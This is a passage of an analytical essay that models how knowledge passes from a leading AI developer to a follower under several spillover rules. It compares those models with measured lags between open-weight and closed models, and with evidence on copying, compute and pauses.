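The lag is even more misleading at first. It falls as if the follower were catching up, although the capability gap grows throughout. Just after automation, the follower moves at 0.25 a month through levels that the leader passed at the old pace of 0.1 a month. Under all four rules that depend on the gap, the lag drops from six months to between 2.2 and 2.4 months within about ten weeks. By then, the follower has reached the level where the leader stood when automation arrived. After that, it moves through levels that the leader passed at the new pace, and the lag rises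 again, returning to six months under the proportional rule.

### Two rows to distrust

In the fixed-lag row, the follower falls 11 times behind within six months, which can't be right. The follower repeats the leader's pre-automation progress of 0.1 a month, although its own automated research would produce 0.2. Spillover is therefore negative, since a follower that learned nothing from the leader would be only 6 times behind by then. A fixed lag makes more sense if the follower automates six months after the leader, when it reaches the same level, but then the lag has to describe the arrival of automation as well as the flow of knowledge.

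In the leaked-share row, which looks the most reassuring, the gap stays constant only because the follower's own research and the leaks add up to exactly the leader's pace. If the leaked share dropped from 0.5 to 0.45 after automation, the follower would fall short of that pace by 0.02 a month and the gap would grow without limit.

The row's figures also depend on the assumption that leaks speed up along with research. If the monthly number of leaks stays the same, spillover remains at 0.05 a month and the gap grows by 0.15 a month. The leader's software is then 11 times as good as the other developer's after one year and 67 times as good after two, which makes the leaked-share rule one of the most extreme rather than the mildest.

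Real spillover is probably a mixture, and any mixture removes the special result of the leaked-share rule. Suppose that half of the initial spillover comes from leaks of new discoveries and half from catch-up in proportion to the gap. After a fourfold speed-up, the leaks grow fourfold automatically, but the catch-up part grows only if the gap does, so the gap still has to rise fourfold, to 2.4, as it does without leaks. The leader's software still ends up 11 times as good, but it gets there more slowly and is 3.7 times as good after a year instead of 5.7. For the other curves too, adding leaks changes how fast the gap grows but not where it ends, as long as the leaked share stays the same.

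### The assumptions behind the long-run gaps

The assumption that the follower does half the work itself doesn't affect any of the long-run figures. If it did only a fifth, spillover would have to be larger at the start, and the fitted values would be larger in the same proportion. The leader's margin over the follower's own research would also grow by that proportion, so the two changes cancel out.

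The size of the initial lead matters under the logistic and Verspagen curves. Under the logistic curve, a follower that starts less than 2.9 months behind would survive a fourfold speed-up, because its initial spillover is far enough below the ceiling to quadruple. A follower that starts two months behind, for instance, would end up 3.6 times behind and stay there, while one that starts six months behind would not survive, even though neither lead was growing before the speed-up. Under Verspagen's curve, the follower would have to start within about one month of the leader to survive.

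### Spillover speeds up as well

Now suppose copying, like research, becomes four times as fast. The catch-up rate δ quadruples in the four rules that use it, and the fixed lag falls from six months to one and a half. The leaked share stays at 0.5 because it has no unit of time.

All six rules now agree. The leader's software stays 1.8 times as good as the follower's, and the lag settles at a month and a half. Everything in the model happens four times as fast, like a film played at four times the speed, so the developers go through the same levels at the same distance from each other. (With the fixed-lag rule, the lag has to shrink gradually over the first month and a half. If it dropped overnight, the follower would leap forward by most of the gap.)

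Between these two cases, the long-run gap depends only on the ratio of the research speed-up to the copying speed-up. If research becomes four times as fast and copying twice as fast, the ratio is 2, and the gap ends up the same as if research had become twice as fast and copying hadn't changed. The table shows the leader's long-run advantage.

| Research speed-up divided by copying speed-up | Fixed lag and proportional | Leaked share | Nelson–Phelps | Logistic | Verspagen |
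|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 | 3.3 times | 1.8 times | 2.6 times | 10 times | grows without limit |
| 4 | 11 times | 1.8 times | 4.3 times | grows without limit | grows without limit |
| 8 | 122 times | 1.8 times | 7.6 times | grows without limit | grows without limit |

Under the logistic curve, the follower falls too far behind to recover once the ratio of research speedup to copying speedup passes 2.2. Under Verspagen's curve, the threshold is only 1.12. Both thresholds assume a six-month lead and would be higher for a shorter one.

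A ratio of 2 is plausible. METR has estimated that Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as it used to, and nobody has shown that copying has sped up as well. But the difference between the rules would take years to become obvious. If research doubled in speed and copying didn't change, the leader's software after two years would be 3.1 times as good as the follower's under the proportional rule and 3.7 times as good under the logistic rule. The logistic figure would rise towards 10 only later.

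Kokotajlo notes that leaks and spying depend on people and institutions, which is a reason to expect a ratio above 1. In the comments on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he was unsure whether slow leaks could outweigh a lead's tendency to shrink in calendar time when everyone progresses faster.

Whether the lead grows or shrinks in this race depends on the spillover rule. Under the proportional rule, the long-run lead in time is six months divided by the speed-up in copying, however fast research becomes. The lead therefore shrinks in months if copying speeds up at all, and it grows in capability if copying speeds up less than research. Under the logistic and Verspagen curves, the lead can grow on both measures. With a ratio of 4, it eventually grows without limit in months as well as in capability.

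### The leader stops

The last test uses the original race, before any automation, but the leader halts completely while the follower's own research continues at 0.05 a month. The table's second column shows how long the follower takes to catch up. The third shows how small a share of the follower's initial progress would have to come from its own research for this to take twelve months, the figure Gan uses.

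| Rule | Catch-up time if half of progress is own research | Own share that gives a 12-month catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | 6 months | impossible |
| Leaked share | 12 months | 50% |
| Proportional | 8.3 months | 20% |
| Nelson–Phelps | 8.6 months | 24% |
| Logistic | 8.0 months | 16% |
| Verspagen | 7.7 months | 11% |

After a halt, spillover continues at full strength under the fixed-lag rule and stops at once under the leaked-share rule. Under the other four rules, it fades as the gap closes.

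Those four rules give similar results under a halt, because their curves differ mainly at large gaps and a halt only makes the gap smaller. They all start with the same spillover and fall to zero when the follower catches up. When half the gap is left, spillover ranges only from 0.021 a month under the Nelson–Phelps curve to 0.034 under Verspagen's. The resulting catch-up times differ by at most a month.

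Uncertainty about the lead affects the catch-up time far more than the choice among the four curves does. Under the proportional rule, if half of the follower's progress is its own, the AI Futures Project's range of 4 to 8 months for the lead gives a catch-up time of 5.5 to 11 months. For a government planning a short pause, a better estimate of the lead would therefore be more useful than knowing which curve is right.

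The curves that leave the follower further behind when research speeds up also bring it level sooner after a halt. Verspagen's curve leaves it furthest behind and brings it level soonest. This happens because every curve has to give the same spillover at a gap of 0.6, so a curve that is weaker at large gaps has to be stronger at small ones.

If the leader halted when its software was 11 times as good, the order would reverse and the differences would be clear. The follower would need about 17 months under the Nelson–Phelps curve, 19 under the proportional rule, 22 under the logistic curve and 26 under Verspagen's. The choice of curve therefore matters much more for a pause that begins late, after research has sped up and the gap has grown, than for one that begins now.

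The third column shows how much the spillover rule affects estimates of the follower's strength. A six-month lag and a twelve-month catch-up time could describe a follower that does half of its own work or one that does a ninth. Gan's estimate is about a fifth. Chip restrictions act on the follower's own research, so their effect depends heavily on the actual share.

### Which results depend on the rule

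Three results hold under all six rules, at least with constant compute and no self-improvement feedback. If copying speeds up as much as research, the capability gap stays the same and the lag shrinks in proportion. Speeding up research more than copying never shrinks the gap. A leader that halts stays ahead for at least as long as the lag.

The outcome of the race depends heavily on the spillover rule. After the same fourfold speed-up, the leader's long-run advantage can stay at 1.8 times, level off at 4.3 or 11 times, or grow forever. The long-run lag can fall to six weeks, return to six months, or increase without limit. A six-month lead can allow a pause of six months or twelve, depending on the rule.

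## What is known about how fast knowledge passes between developers

Lags are the easiest to measure of the numbers that the spillover rules require. Most measurements compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed models, which developers offer only as a service. Since the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese, the same figures are also rough estimates of how far China trails the United States.

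### Lags on public tests

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open-weight model's lag as the number of days between the first time a publicly available closed model scored at least as high and the day the developer published the open model's weights. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current open-weight leader, was 64 days behind on 4 November 2026.

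A follower's measured lag is smallest on the day it releases a model, then grows until a better one comes out. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag, for example, had grown to 93 days by 3 December because 29 days had passed without a better open model. Epoch AI accounts for this by averaging the lag over every day of a period. For January to May 2026, it found an average lag of four months and a gap of 8 points on its capabilities index. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months and about 7 points.

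The four-month figure rests on a lenient test. Epoch AI resamples its benchmark scores many times and treats an open model as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the samples. Requiring the open model's best estimate to be higher raises the lag to six months. The 8-point gap in scores suggests a lag of about seven months, because the highest score in Epoch AI's data rose by 1.1 points a month, from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026.

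The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) gets a similar result with a different method. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions, and estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. Using this method, CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier. Based on CAISI's scores for the two models, GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times DeepSeek's.

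Other assessments of the same DeepSeek model gave very different results. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, an apparently anonymous web chart, uses another Artificial Analysis index. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers only hacking skills.

| Tests | Closed model that DeepSeek V4 Pro resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 months |
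| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks | GPT-5 | 8 months |

Much of the spread in estimates of the lag comes from whether developers could see the tests in advance. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 8–10 months on 8 private benchmarks and 4–6 months on 9 public ones. Epoch AI thinks that developers of open models probably tune them harder to public tests. This fits CAISI's results, in which DeepSeek V4 Pro roughly tied with GPT-5.5 on three sets of competition mathematics, where both scored above 95%, but solved only 44% of a programming test that CAISI keeps private, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5. The longer estimates are therefore more reliable as measures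 of the general lag.

The lag also depends on the skill, so a single number for it averages over differences between skills. In July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the best American models at building web pages and other front ends. A week later, a joint assessment by UK AISI and CAISI (2026) found it well below them at hacking. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

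### Whether the lag is changing

It is unclear whether the lag between developers is shrinking. On hacking, AISI measured a lag of 6–10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and of 4–7 months in July 2026. CAISI's figure has also fallen. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a Chinese model from June 2026 matched GPT-5.2, which was six months older. But Epoch AI's average lag has risen slightly, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) gives a lag at the top of AISI's July range.

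A single release can change the estimated lag substantially. On the web chart, the largest lag was nearly ten months, for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. In the comparison of private and public benchmarks, the lag was smallest around DeepSeek-R1, released less than a month later. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models once every model does well on them, so SemiAnalysis splits the history into eras and uses different benchmarks for each.

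Extrapolating from data on the gap between open and closed models is risky. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fits trends to METR's measurements of the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It finds that open models are 4.4 months behind and that closed models can handle tasks 1.74 times as long. But in the fitted trends, task length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would take the lead in about eleven months. Most writers assume that followers are too weak to overtake the leader, so the fitted trends probably won't last.

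### Models that outsiders can't test

All these figures compare released models, and both Raschka and Epoch AI warn that the leaders may have better ones in private. The adjustment is simple:

true lag = public lag + leader's release delay − follower's release delay.

If the leader keeps a new model to itself for four months before releasing it, and the follower releases a comparable model after one month, a four-month gap between the releases means the follower built its model seven months after the leader. This difference matters for a race to automate AI research because developers can use a model for research before they sell it.

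Release delays also make trends in the public lag harder to interpret. If the leader starts holding its models back for longer, the public frontier gets older and the public lag shrinks, even though the follower hasn't gained on the leader. This could explain some of the narrowing since 2025, but outsiders can't check because the companies don't publish when they finish their models.

The lags between American companies' public models are much shorter. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which was released at the start of September according to Raschka's dates. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra shared first place. With leads this short, a difference of a few weeks in how long companies wait to release their models could reverse the order.

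### How much of a lead is private knowledge

These lags compare finished models, so they reflect training compute as well as software.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected training compute and scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of a model's score is explained by training compute, how much all developers gained over time at the same compute, and how much better some developers did than others, which is the "secret sauce" of the title.

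At the frontier, compute explains 80–90% of performance. The compute behind the best model grew nearly 5,000-fold over the period, while shared progress in methods was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase. Methods matter far more below the frontier. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a modest score fell 50-fold, and shared progress and developers' own methods ("secret sauce") contributed about equally to that fall.

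That even split doesn't establish a leaked share of one half. The study's secret-sauce figure compares a Google model with a later Nvidia model, so it measures how the two companies differ, not how many of its own discoveries either company kept private. Shared progress includes methods that several developers found independently, which isn't spillover. The study also counts the use of a stronger "teacher" model as secret sauce, so a developer that trained on a rival's outputs would appear to have private technology of its own.

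The estimates allow a rough calculation of the capability gap in software. In the full sample, OpenAI got as much out of a unit of training compute as DeepSeek got out of 4.6 units, which is a G of about 1.5. When the sample includes only major developers, the ratio falls to 1.9. But the standard error on OpenAI's figure alone is a factor of about 7.5, so the data can't establish that OpenAI was ahead. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which now dominate the frontier, and had to use outside estimates of compute for many closed models.

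Later models suggest that followers may be closer in software than in capability. According to Epoch AI's data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was trained with about an eleventh of the compute used for GPT-5, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. Six months of software progress is equivalent to only about 1.7 to 3.2 times as much compute, so Moonshot seems to have used its compute more efficiently than OpenAI did the summer before.

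The comparison makes Moonshot look better than it should, because OpenAI was trying to build the best model it could, not the cheapest one at that level. It is fairer to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model that came out a month earlier and scored slightly lower on CAISI's scale. DeepSeek's model was cheaper to use on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared costs. Prices include profit margins, so they are a rough guide to efficiency. Still, a follower that is eight months behind in top capability but about level on cost at lower capability mainly lacks scale.

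### Methods that need scale

Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested how much the benefit of a method depends on scale. They started from an earlier estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed the main innovations one at a time from small models, they could account for less than a factor of 10. Innovations they didn't test themselves added less than another factor of 10.

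When researchers compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM at several sizes, the transformer's advantage grew with compute. Suppose a method's benefit doubles with every tenfold increase in compute and makes the leader's largest training run 8 times as efficient. A follower with a tenth of the compute would get a factor of 4, even if it copied the method perfectly.

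The result supports the assumption that some spillover is useful only to large developers, but it doesn't show how much of it is. Most of the scale-dependent gain came from one change, which Google published in 2017, and many of the other innovations showed little dependence on scale. Nobody has done the same analysis for the methods that leading developers now keep secret. Cunningham and colleagues write that the leader's progress in algorithms has so far always come with growing compute and might slow down without it.

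### How long copying takes

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, are the best-documented recent case of knowledge passing between developers. OpenAI released the first prominent one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 130 days later, the same lag that Raschka gives. DeepSeek, the follower, also published its training method for others to use, which OpenAI had not done.

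Four months is probably too short an estimate of the true delay, because Reuters had reported on an early stage of the same work, an OpenAI project called Q*, in November 2023, 14 months before R1. The case shows that a rival could match a major advance within months even though the leader had kept the method secret. It doesn't show how much DeepSeek learned from OpenAI, because DeepSeek may have begun its own work before it saw o1-preview.

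The standard older evidence is Edwin Mansfield's *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), a survey of 100 American companies on how soon rivals learned about their innovations. On average, rivals knew of a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how the result worked within about a year of its development. They learned through suppliers, customers, staff who changed jobs, conversations among engineers, and dismantling finished products.

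A one-year delay can be modelled either as a fixed lag of 12 months or as a catch-up rate of about 8% a month, since a follower that does no research of its own trails a steadily advancing leader by 1/δ months, where δ is the monthly catch-up rate. This rate is close to those used for AI, but the agreement means little because Mansfield measured when rivals learned something, not when they could use it, and asked about manufacturing at a time when a new product could take years to develop.

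Nobody seems to have measured how much knowledge moves with AI researchers when they change jobs. Meta is a suggestive case. Its Llama 4 models disappointed many users in 2025, and that summer it hired researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as Claude Opus 4.6 from two months earlier. But Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so the hiring can't fully explain its progress. Chips weren't enough for Amazon to catch up. Its Ergo model was 175 days behind when it was released in December 2026, while Moonshot, a much smaller company, was 64 days behind a month earlier.

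Companies publish less than they used to. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI withheld the model's size, training compute and training method, citing competition as one reason. So many closed developers now do the same that Mertens and colleagues had to rely on outside estimates. Even open-weight developers limit what they disclose. None of the sixteen notable releases Mozilla examined included the full information about training data that the usual definition of open-source AI requires.

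### Why a lag can't identify the rule

Since every spillover rule can reproduce a steady lag, a longer record of steady lags won't show which rule is right.

Combining the lag with figures on compute does give an idea of how much spillover there is. Without any, a follower ends up as far behind in capability as it is in compute:

lag without spillover = log₂(leader's compute / follower's compute) × doubling time of compute.

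Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that new computing capacity doubles every nine months, and that since 2022 72% of the world's compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. If the leading developers were as unequal in compute as their countries, the Chinese developer would fall 26 months behind. Parrack estimates that an American leader has 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese one, which would make the lag 16 months. The measured lags are half that or less, which is good evidence that spillover is substantial.

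The difference in compute isn't conclusive evidence of spillover, because Chinese developers can also rent chips abroad, and the AI Futures Project's smaller estimate of that difference leaves little for spillover to explain. Even an exact measurement of today's spillover wouldn't show how it will respond when research speeds up or the gap widens. Learning that requires seeing what happens after such a change. The next table starts from the same race as before, with a six-month lag and a follower that does half the work itself. In the first two columns of results, the leader makes a sudden advance equal to 4 or 12 months of normal progress. In the last, both developers' research doubles in speed but copying doesn't.

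| Rule | Months until the follower matches a 4-month jump | Months until it matches a 12-month jump | Lag eight months after research doubles in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lag | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Leaked share | 8 | 12 | 3 |
| Nelson–Phelps | 7.5 | 9 | 4.3 |
| Proportional | 8 | 11 | 4.5 |
| Logistic | 8.5 | 13 | 4.6 |
| Verspagen | 9.5 | 19 | 4.8 |

The rules are easiest to tell apart when the jump is large. Telling them apart with a small jump requires measurements accurate to within about a month, but published estimates of the lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro alone range from two to eight months.

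### The episodes that come closest to a test

The best candidate so far is the April 2026 jump in hacking ability. AISI described the advances by Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as some of the largest it had seen. It warned in July that its estimate of a 4–7 month gap between open and closed models didn't predict whether open models would repeat these advances. Kimi K3 fell well short of them that month. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Moonshot's October model performed about as well as a closed model from June. AISI concludes that the gap "has broadly held".

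The follower therefore needed three to seven months to match the April jump, about the same as its lag before it, as a fixed lag predicts. If the jump was worth a year of normal progress, the result counts against the other rules in the table, unless copying has become faster. If it was worth four months, several of those rules fit too, since the follower may have started only four or five months behind. The finding is only weak evidence for a fixed lag, because it covers one skill and AISI doesn't express the jump in months of progress.

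The general acceleration in 2026 is a second candidate. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on Epoch AI's index in November, and Bogaart and colleagues note that this is above the earlier trend. The top score rose by about 2.2 points a month from April to November, twice the pace of the preceding eight months, though the margin of error on each score is several points. If research doubled in speed in April, the lag by December should be about three months with a constant leaked share, about four and a half months under the rules that depend on the gap, and still six months if the lag is fixed.

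Raschka's figure for the lag on 3 December is about three months. But Raschka's method also gave short lags before the acceleration, including 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so the result can't be compared with a six-month starting point taken from other tests. If copying had doubled in speed along with research, every rule would predict three months. Another year of measurements with the same method would be more informative, because the lag should rise back towards six months under the proportional rule and stay near three if copying has sped up.

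No leading developer has halted, so the best test of how quickly a follower catches up isn't available. The closest substitute is a case where a leader cuts off one channel through which knowledge passes, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when they stopped Moonshot from training on their models' outputs. If that channel supplied a tenth of Moonshot's progress, losing it would add about three days a month to Moonshot's lag. After six months, the added lag would be just over two weeks, which is too small for current methods to detect.

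Very large gaps are also informative because the catch-up curves differ most there, but there are few careful measurements of followers that far behind. Meta's recovery suggests that a rich developer can return from a poor position within a year. This is some evidence against the lockout that Cohen and Levinthal describe, but it provides little evidence about followers that can't buy chips and hire staff on that scale.

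Better data would have to come from the developers. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish, among other things, how fast their algorithmic efficiency is growing. If a leader and a follower both published this, along with their starting levels on a common scale, outsiders could track the software gap directly during an acceleration instead of inferring it from the release dates of finished models.
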